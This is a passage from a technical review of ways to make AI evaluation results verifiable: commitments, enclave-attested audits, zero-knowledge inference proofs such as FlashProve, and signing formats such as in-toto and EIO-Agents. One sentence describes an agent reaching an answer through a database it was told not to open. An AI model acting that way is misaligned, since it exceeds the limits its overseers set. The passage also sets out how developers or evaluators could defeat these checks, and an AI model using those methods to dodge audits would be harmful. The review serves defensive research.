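Karamuk and colleagues timed NoCherry on a laptop with a list of 100,000 items. Creating the salted commitments took 200 milliseconds, and signing them took 85 milliseconds. Checking a receipt offline took 119 milliseconds when the protocol selected a fixed number of items, and 239 milliseconds when each item had its own draw. Checking 10,000 opened items took another 316 or 454 milliseconds.

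Storage is the larger overhead. The commitment is a flat list that takes about 67 bytes per item: 64 hexadecimal digits, two quotation marks and a comma. For 100,000 items the list takes 6.7 megabytes, and every receipt contains all of it.

With a Merkle tree, the evaluator would send each server a single 32-byte root. To check one opened item, a reader would need an inclusion proof of at most 17 digests, or 544 bytes. The saving is smaller for someone who checks all 10,000 opened items, as the table shows. These sizes exclude the records and salts, which the evaluator has to supply in any case.

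| Form of the commitment | Data needed to check a 10% sample |
|---|---|
| Flat list in hexadecimal | 6.7 MB |
| Flat list in raw bytes | 3.2 MB |
| Merkle root, separate inclusion proofs | Up to 5.4 MB |
| Merkle root, one combined proof | About 0.85 MB |

A combined proof is much smaller because it includes each digest only once and leaves out any that the verifier can compute from other opened items.

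The Merkle version would work only when the protocol selects a fixed number of items. In that mode, the beacon's value, the root and the number of items determine which positions the evaluator must open. In the other mode, each item's draw depends on its own salted digest, so a verifier would need the full list to check that no selected item was missing. Nobody has built the Merkle version yet, and there is little need for it because the flat list for a test of 10,000 items is only 670 kilobytes.

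### Checking a score with the developer's help

NoCherry helps outsiders judge the questions. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) examines how little work an auditor needs to do to check the score itself if the developer does most of it.

Suppose a developer claims that a model scores 87% when its true score is 82%. Without the developer's marks, an auditor needs to run and mark about 560 random items to tell the two scores apart with a 5% risk of error either way. If the developer first has to submit its own mark for every item in a large random sample, it has to falsely mark about 5% of the items as correct to reach 87%. An auditor who rechecks 60 of those items at random then has a 95% chance of finding at least one false mark.

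In general, an auditor working alone needs a number of evaluations proportional to 1/g² to detect an error of size g. With the developer's help, the auditor needs only a number proportional to 1/g, while the developer does a number proportional to 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do better by more than a constant factor.

The developer can state the total for the whole sample and then the totals for its two halves, instead of sending every mark. The auditor, who has secretly picked one item, names the half that contains it, and they repeat the split until only that item is left. The auditor then marks the item and compares the result with the developer's mark. This resembles following one path down a sum tree, except that the developer commits to each pair of totals by stating them before it knows which half the auditor will choose.

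The constant factors can cancel much of the benefit. One of the protocols allows for two graders who sometimes disagree. For an error of 5 points and a 5% risk of a wrong verdict, its formula requires up to 2,631 evaluations by the auditor, even if the graders always agree. A standard bound for simple random sampling gives 2,951. The gain is larger at an error of 1 point, with about 13,000 evaluations instead of 74,000.

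The auditor needs more evaluations when graders disagree. If the developer's and the auditor's graders differ on 2% of items, an error of 5 points leaves a usable gap of only 5 − 2 × 2 = 1 point, and the auditor needs about 25 times as many evaluations as with perfect agreement. This seriously limits the check for tests of whether answers are harmful or useful, because people often disagree about how to grade them.

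Couteau and colleagues also propose public test sets that many auditors can share. Everyone first fixes the model, the grading rules and a program that generates questions. A later lottery draw or beacon value determines which questions the program generates. The developer runs the model on them once, and each auditor rechecks a few. A lottery is a reasonable source of randomness because anyone able to rig it would normally have a more profitable use for that ability.

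This works only for generated questions. With data from real users, the auditor still has to collect a number of fresh examples proportional to 1/g², however much the developer helps. A score on generated questions also may not carry over to real ones. If the two distributions differ by 1 percentage point in total, the overall score can be off by at most 1 point. For a group that makes up 5% of the questions, the bound is 50 points.

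### PeerBench

Glinka and Wolff also worked on PeerBench, the testing platform that Wohnig and colleagues propose. The proposal already included using public randomness to choose which committed items to reveal, and NoCherry works out that step in detail.

In PeerBench, anyone who passes an identity check can contribute a private test with a program for scoring it.

1. The contributor commits to the test and the scoring program.
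2. The platform arranges for every registered model to answer the test once. The contributor keeps the logs and computes the scores.
3. At least three reviewers see a small random part of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
4. The test joins a pool of fixed size, and its rating helps determine how much it counts in the models' overall scores.
5. When the platform retires a test, it publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews so that anyone can compare them with the commitment. It never uses the test for new scores again.

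A test's weight also depends on its author's reputation:

weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation/100))

A test rated 0 by a contributor with a reputation of 200 therefore still has a weight of 0.6, which seems too high. The reviewers' incentives look like a bigger weakness. Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings agree with the consensus, and they can see one another's ratings, so they can gain reputation by copying. An easy improvement would be to have reviewers commit to their ratings before anyone reveals theirs, as Pardasani and Singh propose for AI judges.

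Rolling replacement limits leaks but makes scores harder to compare, because models tested at different times get different questions. A developer's new model may also have been trained on questions that an earlier model received. Testing all models at once on the same secret questions would be fairer, but developers would have to wait. Wohnig and colleagues plan to offer both options, though their prototype prioritizes immediate testing.

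A prototype of PeerBench is online, but nobody has yet used the current version of NoCherry in production. Karamuk and colleagues intend to use it in a video benchmark shared by several institutions. Each invited institution would hold private test cases under one known identity, which would limit repeated draws. Opening the selected cases would be compulsory.

On PeerBench, model developers provide the connection through which the platform reaches their models. A developer could connect a stronger model than the one it sells, and even a perfect random check of the questions wouldn't reveal the switch.

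## Tying the score to the model that was run

In the running example, the evaluator sent 10,000 questions to the developer's interface and got text back. The evaluator wrote "acme-large-2026-09-14" in the result record because the developer had given that name for the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a provider might run under such a name to save money, including a smaller model, a copy with lower-precision numbers, a version that skips layers, a cheaper system prompt, or a stored answer to a similar question. If the provider does this only occasionally, users can't tell from the text. During an evaluation, the developer has the opposite incentive and might run something better than what it sells.

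The evaluator can cheat too, by naming a model it didn't test or inventing the 8,200.

### What a digest of the weights settles

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. An evaluator with only online access can't hash the weight files, so it can only copy a digest that the developer supplies, and it can't determine whether that digest is right by asking the model questions.

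A published digest is still useful, because the developer can't later pass off different weights as those of September 2026. If a regulator obtains the files in 2031, it can hash them and compare the result with the published digest. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files, check the digest and repeat the test.

The digest doesn't show that these weights answered the questions. It also doesn't cover the system prompt, the sampling settings or the software that ran the model. Harmless changes, such as splitting the same weights into different files or converting them to another number format, change the digest completely, so readers can't distinguish a conversion from a new model.

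### Running the test in an enclave

One remedy is to run the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a fresh key pair. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and digests of the firmware and the image.
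2. The developer and the auditor check the chip's signature with the vendor's public key, and compare the digests with those of an image they have inspected.
3. The developer encrypts the weights for the enclave's key and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the questions and the marking code, which it has agreed with a regulator beforehand.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
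5. The enclave releases a single aggregate result, such as 8,200 correct answers. The chip signs a second statement that ties the result to the weights and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a transparency log.

The chip's signed statements are called hardware attestations. This arrangement hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor, so for the evaluator in the running example it is better than testing through the developer's interface.

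The second attestation should be a signature over

(image digests, weights digest, digest of the questions and code, result)

The paper's text describes it this way, but in its pseudocode the chip signs the digests without the result, which the enclave publishes separately. In a system built exactly from the pseudocode, someone could change the result from 8,200 to 8,900 and the chip's signature would still verify. Adding the result to the signed values fixes this. The enclave could also add the Merkle root of the per-item records, so that the auditor could open single items later.

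A separate protocol covers the model that customers use. A serving enclave loads the weights, hashes them, and shuts down if the digest differs from the audited one. Each reply comes with an attestation covering the weights digest, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. This is the strongest part of the design, but it works only if the developer serves its customers from enclaves as well.

### What the prototype cost

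Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no graphics processors (GPUs). They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, with its weights reduced to 4 bits each to save memory. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarization and toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model outside an enclave and the 16-bit version on a GPU.

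| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper reports that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, which matches the run without an enclave ($2.61 / $0.12). With the enclave, the ratio is about 48 ($5.80 / $0.12). At these rates, a million-token test would take more than six days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with less than an hour and a half and $1.20 on the GPU.

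Most of the difference comes from using ordinary processors, since the enclave itself only doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclave support to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold, but they haven't measured this.

An enclave can make a reduced copy of a model and attest that the copy came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then have the copy audited and deploy the original. But the attestation shows only where the copy came from. In their test, the copy scored 51.4% on MMLU, 7.5 points below the 16-bit model, a gap they attribute to lower numerical precision and a different context size. The copy's attested score would therefore have been a poor guide to the original's performance.

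### Trusting the chip

Readers of an attestation have to trust both the chip's vendor, which holds the keys behind the signature, and the enclave's isolation. Researchers have broken that isolation in several products by observing side effects of the computation or by interfering with the processor or its memory from outside. A vendor can usually fix the flaw, and verifiers can then reject attestations from the old firmware. Results attested before the fix are open to doubt, much like records signed with a key that somebody may have stolen.

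An auditor can repeat the test on chips from different vendors, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that one broken enclave is then enough to leak the model's weights and the test questions.

The December 2026 announcements also raise concerns about leaks. The prototype protects uploads with a key exchange based on the same curve as Ed25519. If that curve turns out to be weak, anyone who recorded the encrypted traffic could recover the weights, and no renewal afterward would help. The paper recommends considering post-quantum alternatives for real deployments.

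Enclaves also don't prevent anyone from leaving out runs, so the experiment manifest is still necessary. The host machine's owner controls its network connection and could cut it before the enclave publishes a bad result. The protocol explicitly doesn't cover such denial-of-service attacks. The prototype's 4-bit model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU in three setups, a spread Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling, so repeating a test until it goes well can raise the reported score here too.

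### Proofs of evaluation results

A mathematical proof can replace the trust in a chip. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that a program produced a certain output. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, presented the first complete demonstration for evaluation results. Their system works in two main steps:

```
Setup(weights, architecture)                    → proving key, verification key
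Prove(proving key, weights, question, answer)   → proof, with H(weights) and the answer
```

The developer runs the second step for every question. A verifier uses the verification key to check each proof, confirms that H(weights), the digest of the weights, is the same in every proof, and scores the answers. For a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the verification key and the proofs for the whole test set together take up less than 100 megabytes.

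The developer can publish these proofs as a bundle or combine them into a single proof of the score. A bundle reveals every answer, so others can later calculate other figures, such as the accuracy for different groups of people. Competitors can also use the answers to train a copycat model. A combined proof hides the answers, but it takes more computation, and somebody has to audit the program that calculates the score.

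South and colleagues note that such a proof shows only that a model with this score exists. A developer could train a model on a public test, prove that it scores 99%, and sell a different one. Requiring the developer to publish H(weights) before anyone writes the questions would prevent it from training that model on them. Customers could later challenge the developer to prove that a reply they received came from weights with the same digest.

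The proof for a challenge can come hours after the reply, so it doesn't slow down the service. Customers also don't need a proof for every reply. If the developer secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of requests, 30 random challenges will catch it with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

Language models were the difficult case in 2024. The system needed a separate proof for each token, and the demonstration used a small model similar to GPT-2.

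### How a short proof covers a long computation

Most of the work in running a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. It is much cheaper to check a product than to compute it. Suppose somebody claims that A·B = C for matrices with n rows and n columns. The verifier picks a random column r of n numbers and tests whether

C·r = A·(B·r)

This takes about 3n² multiplications, while the ordinary way of computing A·B takes n³. Here is a small example with a wrong number in C:

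```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |    r = | 1 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |        | 2 |

B·r = (17, 23)      A·(B·r) = (63, 143)      C·r = (63, 145)
```

The last entry of C should be 50, so the check fails. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime near 2³¹ and r is random, a wrong product passes with probability at most about 2⁻³¹.

Proof systems for language models use more elaborate checks of this kind, because the verifier usually doesn't have the matrices. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for open-weight models, the prover's software encodes the weights and intermediate values with an error-correcting code, which makes two different sets of values differ in at least half of their encoded entries. The software then commits to the entries with Merkle trees and opens a random selection. Changing one weight would change so many entries that the selection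 would almost certainly reveal it.

The random choices come from hashing the commitments, so the proof is a file that anyone can check offline. A dishonest prover can change its commitments slightly and try again, just as an evaluator can redraw its sample. The defense is to make each attempt so unlikely to succeed that retrying is hopeless. Solberg puts the error at about 2⁻¹⁰³, counting some extra work the prover has to do.

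All of this requires exact arithmetic, but ordinary models use floating-point numbers, so their results can change even with the number of requests a server processes together. The provider therefore has to replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the proof applies to that version.

### FlashProve

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves which model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), one intended use is to let independent evaluators confirm that they are testing the model the public gets.

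The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements:

| | FlashProve |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment to the weights | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |
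| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time, compared with ordinary serving software | About 72 times, or 94 times under the heaviest load |

FlashProve is much faster than VerInf, an earlier system. Infobae reports Anthropic's comparison, in which VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. Attestable, a company unrelated to Attestable Audits, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but has not published its code. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

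If the developer in the running example attached a FlashProve proof to each of the 10,000 answers, and every request filled the 1,024-token window, one H100 would need about 26 hours to generate the proofs, which would take up 188 gigabytes. Checking them one at a time, at 17 seconds each, would take two days. The extra threads hardly speed up a single check, so the evaluator should check 24 proofs at once, one per thread, which would take about two and a half hours if the machine has enough memory.

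Checking only a sample takes even less computation. The evaluator collects all the answers before asking for proofs of 100 random ones. If another model answered 500 of the 10,000 questions, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of those answers, and the developer can't produce a valid proof for it.

FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at a time, which rules out long conversations and most tests of AI agents. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and it works only for models that, like Maverick, activate only part of their weights for each token. Infobae also reports Anthropic's warning that the time needed to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.

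After about 16 million requests, the provider has to prepare a new commitment. Customers then need a way to verify that it contains the same weights as the one in the evaluator's result record.

Anthropic wrote a slow reference verifier and machine-checked proofs that the protocol is sound. The proofs don't cover the fast verifier that people would normally use, although the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic describes the software as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

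### Proven answers and ordinary answers

By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the one the whole-number model ranks highest after the given text. That is enough for a multiple-choice question answered with A, B, C or D. For longer replies, an optional mode checks every token against a looser rule than "highest-ranked". FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and Solberg points out that a reply somebody has cut short still passes as complete.

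The whole-number model also disagrees fairly often with the ordinary one. Solberg cites FlashProve's own measurements, in which the two models' top choices differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would have a 0.932¹⁰⁰ chance of matching throughout, or less than 0.1%. Ticong reports a consistent result from Anthropic's test of real replies, in which none of 192 replies generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position.

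An honest developer that serves the ordinary model would therefore often fail a strict check. The clean solution is to serve the whole-number model to everyone and evaluate that same model. Solberg's results suggest this is feasible. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the 16-bit version at only 86.3% of positions, but the whole-number versions of two related models scored within 1.7 points of their 16-bit versions on a knowledge test and a mathematics test. In Solberg's serving software, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B was as fast as a common 8-bit version for a single user and reached 79% of the 8-bit version's speed with 32 requests at once.

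Sable's proofs also cover more than FlashProve's. They cover every token of a reply, the stopping rule, and random sampling from a seed that depends on a number the client supplies. Proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, or $640 for 10,000 requests. However, the proofs are much larger, at about 135 megabytes each, and they aren't zero-knowledge. Around 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now the system suits only open-weight models.

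Song, an independent researcher, proposes a different answer to the mismatch that leaves the ordinary model unchanged. Song's FlashProve-Next checks random pieces of the floating-point computation and allows for normal rounding errors. If half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has almost no chance of escaping detection.

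With the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes proofs about 6.6 times as resource-intensive. The default settings would catch a developer that answers with a different model, which is the main worry in an evaluation, but they would be weak evidence that the model gave exactly the reported answer to a particular question.

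### Running the test again

The oldest check is to have a second party repeat the test, which is simple with an open-weight model. The second party downloads the weights, compares their digest with the one in the result record, and reruns the test with the recorded prompts and settings. With 10,000 questions, chance alone should rarely make the scores of two honest runs differ by more than about one percentage point, so a larger gap would call for an explanation.

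Individual answers are harder to compare because floating-point results can differ between honest runs. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the model's operator store a fingerprint of the model's internal values, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Anyone with the weights can recompute the values for the same text and check whether they are close enough to the fingerprint. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number precision and raised no false alarms, on several kinds of hardware. The fingerprints for 10,000 answers of 320 tokens each would take about 26 megabytes, which is small enough to add to the per-item records of an open-weight model.

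For a closed model, the second party must either get access to the weights or use the developer's interface. By then the interface may serve a newer model, and the developer can recognize the test and treat it specially. If both runs give 82%, that is good evidence that the evaluator didn't invent the score, but little evidence of what ordinary customers get. A regulator could send staff to the developer's premises to hash the weights and watch the run. This would give the same assurance as an enclave, except that readers would be trusting the regulator's staff instead of a chip vendor.

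Repeating the test also means showing the private questions to one more organization.

| Method | What it shows | Who has to be trusted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight digest in a signed record | Which weights the issuer says it tested | The issuer | Hashing the files once |
| Second run with the weights | Another party got a similar score from weights with this digest | The second party | About the same as the first run |
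| Attestable Audits | Weights with this digest got this score on a fixed test | The chip's vendor and the enclave's isolation | 48 times GPU inference in the prototype |
| FlashProve | The whole-number version of the committed model gives this answer | Nobody, if the cryptography and the verifier's software are sound | 72 to 94 times the GPU time, plus 19 MB and 17 seconds per request |

For an open-weight model, the second run is clearly the best value. For a closed model, enclaves with GPU support look like the most practical choice in the near future, because they also keep the questions from the developer and aren't limited to 1,024 tokens. Proofs are more attractive where the parties can't agree on a chip vendor, as may happen between governments.

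None of these methods replaces the signed result record. A hardware attestation is itself a signature over digests, and a second party has to sign its findings before anyone else can rely on them. A FlashProve proof refers to a commitment that the developer has to publish under its own name. The proof also covers only the model's answers, not their score, so somebody still has to grade them against the answer key and sign the total.

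The evaluator should put the model commitment in the result record and the digest of each proof in the matching per-item record, so that no one can attach genuine proofs from one evaluation to the score of another. When the evaluator opens question 4,711, it can then provide the model proof with the salt and the inclusion proof. A regulator who wants to check this evidence offline in 2031 will also need the chip vendor's certificates or a working copy of the proof verifier. Since FlashProve is unmaintained, the evaluator should archive the verifier now.

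## Proposed formats for AI evaluation reports, and their use so far

An evaluator that wants to publish signed results can use an existing file format. Software companies already exchange signed statements about programs, such as who built a program and which tests it passed, and since 2025 some have done the same for AI models. Others have designed new kinds of reports specifically for evaluations, though some of these still lack signatures.

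### Signing a model's files

A downloadable AI model is usually a folder of dozens of files, including the weights and settings. If the developer signed each file separately, users would have to check many signatures, and nothing would show that the files belong together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a format for signing the whole folder at once. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.

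1. The developer's software hashes every file in the folder.
2. It lists each file's path with its digest.
3. It signs the whole list once, inside a DSSE envelope.
4. It saves the result as a separate file in Sigstore's bundle format, so the model's own files stay as they were.

A user's software checks the signature on the list of digests, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the list. A signed list like this is an alternative to a Merkle tree for small tests. It also suits model files well, since a model with 50 files needs only 1,600 bytes of digests.

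CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) notes that model sites often offer the same weights in several file formats. With a separate digest for each file, someone who downloads one format can check just those files. The paper also suggests hashing the list of digests into a single root digest, so that other documents can refer to the model by one value. An evaluator that has the weights could include this value in its result record.

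Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog, according to CoSAI. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the format, says that Google's model site Kaggle is adopting it too. These signatures cover the model's files but not its test scores.

### From files to scores

When Google announced the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025, it said a new group would work on tamper-proof evaluation results and model cards, the summaries that developers publish about their models. The group belongs to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose contributors include Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and Anthropic.

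CoSAI's paper from September 2025 divides model signing into three levels. The right-hand column applies them to the running example.

| Level | What people sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files | The developer signs the files of acme-large |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links between a model and the models or data behind it | A customer signs its adapted version and refers to the developer's signature |
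| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy | Statements about how a model was made and what it can do | The evaluator signs the 8,200 correct answers out of 10,000 |

A signed score takes the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". Anyone can issue such a statement, so an outside evaluator doesn't need the developer's permission. Readers decide whether they trust A, then check the signature. If A turns out to have signed something false, they can stop trusting its other statements.

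Companies could automate these decisions. For example, a bank could set its software to load only models with a signed score of at least 80% from an evaluator on the bank's list. A model could meet that requirement with the best score from ten runs, so the bank should also require the experiment manifest and all ten result records.

CoSAI overstates the protection signing gives developers when it says that signing makes them immune to claims of negligence, because a signature on a false score is evidence against whoever signed it.

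The plan still lacked details in 2025. Maruseac and colleagues reserved an optional section for extra information but said support for it would come later. CoSAI suggests adding a model card as a new field but does not specify what a signed score should contain.

### The running example as an in-toto statement

The signed list of files uses the in-toto statement format, a general format for signed claims about software. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* requires every statement to have a subject, which is the thing it describes, and a type, which specifies how software should read the rest. The remaining details go into a field called the predicate.

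One existing type is for test results. With it, the 82% result would look like this:

```json
{
  "_type": "…/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "acme-large-2026-09-14",
    "digest": {"sha256": "c4d9…71be"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "…/test-result/v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [
      {"name": "test set", "digest": {"sha256": "7c1f…e09a"}},
      {"name": "prompts", "digest": {"sha256": "b35d…4f12"}}
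    ],
    "passedTests": ["1", "2", "4", "…"],
    "failedTests": ["3", "5", "…"]
  }
}
```

(Real statements have full web addresses in place of the shortened type names.)

The in-toto type suits ordinary software tests, where a program either passes or fails, but it has no field for a number, such as a score of 82%. Its only fields are a result, a configuration, a link, and lists of tests that passed, failed or produced a warning.

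| Part of the result record | Place in the test-result type |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | The subject, which must also have a digest |
| Test set and prompts | The configuration, by digest |
| Software version, scorer and sampling settings | A separate file that the configuration lists by digest |
| Counts of correct, incorrect and excluded items | None |
| Merkle root | None |
| Date | None |
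| Manifest digest and run number | None |

A reader could recover the 8,200 by counting the names under `passedTests`. The two lists would take up about 69 kilobytes, which is manageable, but anyone could see from them which questions the model got wrong.

An in-toto statement must include a digest of its subject, but an evaluator that tested the model through the developer's interface can only copy the digest the developer provides. It could instead make its own log the subject and put the model's name in the predicate. That is more honest, but someone searching for statements about the model's digest won't find the result, because in-toto matches subjects by digest and not by name.

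A subject can have several digests made with different hash functions, and in-toto counts two subjects as the same if any one digest matches. A developer could exploit this rule too. If a statement lists both a SHA-1 and a SHA-256 digest, the developer could prepare two models with the same SHA-1 digest, have one tested and sell the other, and software that accepts SHA-1 would report a match. Verifiers should therefore ignore the weaker digest. The specification leaves the two sides to agree on acceptable algorithms.

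The cleanest solution is to define a new in-toto predicate type for evaluation results. Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* explains that in-toto keeps a registry of vetted types but lets anyone define another. The whole example record, including its counts and Merkle root, would then fit into the predicate, and existing signing tools could handle it. Getting evaluators to agree on one type is harder. If each defines its own, programs will still be able to verify the signatures but not compare the scores.

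### Reports for AI agents

Wattamwar and colleagues released the Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP) in August 2026 to standardize how AI agents built with different software are tested. A testing program starts the agent and gives it a task. The agent's software returns the answer, a list of the tools the agent used, and a summary of why the agent acted as it did. A file written beforehand sets separate checks for each part, and the agent fails if any check fails. An agent that finds the right answer in a database it was told not to open can therefore fail.

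The program writes its report as JSON and as a web page but signs neither. Wattamwar and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who handles the report can edit it. They plan to hash the test file, the agent's version and the model identifiers, and to sign the finished report. Even then, the list of tools would come from the agent's own software, which could omit an unfavorable entry before anyone signs the report.

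They also plan a sealed mode that replaces the expected answers with commitments, so that a team building an agent can't tune it to the answers. A team that runs the testing program itself could easily get around this, because the program needs the salts to check the answers, and with the salts the team can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. An outside evaluator would have to keep the salts and do the checking.

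ECP has a working Python implementation, adapters for four popular agent frameworks and a tool for testing other implementations. Wattamwar and colleagues have not yet measured whether ECP finds more faults than checking the final answer alone, and nobody outside the team has used it at scale.

### Rebuilding a report from its evidence

Even with a signature and a common format, an evaluator can report 8,900 correct answers when the log contains 8,200. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) addresses this by letting readers derive the report again themselves.

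1. The evaluator collects the conversations, tool calls, marks and other evidence from a test in a bundle.
2. A program turns the bundle into a report by fixed rules and computes the SHA-256 digest of the report in canonical JSON.
3. A reader with the same bundle and the same version of the program repeats the conversion and compares the digests.

Bousetouane tested this by changing a report's recommendation from "block" to "pass", which would have cleared an agent for release. The verifier rejected the report on three grounds. One was that the recommendation no longer followed from the report's own findings, which a reader can check without the bundle. The software also includes a self-test that plants 31 different faults in a valid report and requires the verifier to catch all of them.

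The rules limit what AI judges can establish. A finding counts as proven only if a program or an identified person made it and it cites something the agent did. Even a unanimous panel of AI judges can only send an agent to human review, not block its release.

The reports also include an explanation of each score. In one of Bousetouane's examples, an agent scores 96.1 for resisting hallucination. According to the explanation, the agent failed 2 of 16 applicable checks, and the score excludes 8 more because the evaluator itself failed. Since 14 out of 16 is 87.5%, the score evidently involves some weighting, and a reader who saw only the 96.1 would probably assume the agent had failed fewer checks.

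A matching digest shows that the report follows from the bundle but not, as Bousetouane says, that the bundle came from a real test. Somebody could change 700 wrong answers to correct ones in the bundle, run the program again and publish a new report that passes every check. A reader would notice only with a trustworthy copy of the original digest. The project lists signatures as a next step.

The full check also requires the whole bundle, so for a private test only a trusted auditor could do it. Other readers would still need a Merkle tree to check individual items.

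Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, the company that created EIO-Agents. The company's own tool was the first to produce these reports. The software is open source, but it still needs a second, independent implementation.

### Signed answers with unchecked marks

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, come closer to signed evaluations, although their main subject is training. Their software records every update to a model during training, so that others can check which data went into it. It also repeats a random share of the updates, 1% in the experiments, to confirm that the recorded data produced the recorded change. If a developer secretly used other data in k updates, and each repetition of such an update would expose it, the chance of catching the developer is

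1 − 0.99ᵏ

For 300 updates, that is about 95%.

The records form a signed hash chain with a new key for each record:

record i = (contents, hash of record i − 1, public key i + 1, signature with private key i)

After each signature, the software hashes the private key to derive the next one and stops using the old one. A thief who steals key 500 can forge later records but can't work backward to key 499. An evaluator could sign its results the same way and delete each old key, so that a thief who broke in during 2028 couldn't forge a result from 2026. The evaluator would also have to protect the long-term key that starts each chain.

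In Liu and Sharma's faster version, the keys are inside a deliberately scrambled program on the developer's own computer. The design assumes that the developer can't extract the program's code or change its behavior, which is a strong assumption because the developer controls the machine and has a reason to cheat.

Developers can send their chains to a public leaderboard, which checks them, signs the outcome and stores it. The same software can record the inputs and outputs of an evaluation, but the leaderboard doesn't verify the scoring. Liu and Sharma left the scoring method open so that people could use any kind of test, including ones where a model acts in a simulated environment. The total score could therefore be false even when there is good evidence that the model gave the recorded answers.

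The training records may be more useful to evaluators than the signed answers. They include a hash of every passage of a certain length in the training data, so the owner of a private test can hash passages from its questions and look for matches to check whether the developer trained on the test. This finds only exact copies, though, since a reworded question has different hashes.

Recording increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11% for a model with 2 billion weights, the largest in the experiments. Liu and Sharma tested the system on training runs but did not report a comparable test of recorded evaluations.

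### The formats compared

| Format | What the signature covers | Checking single items | Public log | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Every file of a model, by digest | Yes, file by file | Yes, if the developer signs with Sigstore's public service | Software in use, including for NVIDIA's catalog |
| in-toto test-result type | The subject's digest, a verdict and the names of tests | Only whether a named test passed | Depends on the signing tool | A published type without a field for scores |
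| Evaluation Context Protocol | Nothing yet | No proofs for single items | None | Experimental software |
| EIO-Agents | Nothing yet, though each report has a digest | Yes, because each piece of evidence has its own digest | None | Open-source software from one company |
| Training Witnesses | Each training update, and optionally the inputs and outputs of an evaluation | Yes, for passages in the training data | None, but a website checks and stores the chains | A working leaderboard, with tests on small models |

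None of these formats offers everything the evaluator in the running example needs. The most practical combination today is probably an in-toto statement with a new type for results, a Merkle root for the 10,000 answers, and registration in a SCITT log. All the parts exist, but the evaluator would have to put them together. Unlike the formats in the table, ClaimReceipt covers the list of planned runs.

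### Who signs results today

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of the evaluation services that Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Google offer their customers. None of the three services signs its results. OpenAI had scheduled its service to shut down on November 30, 2026.

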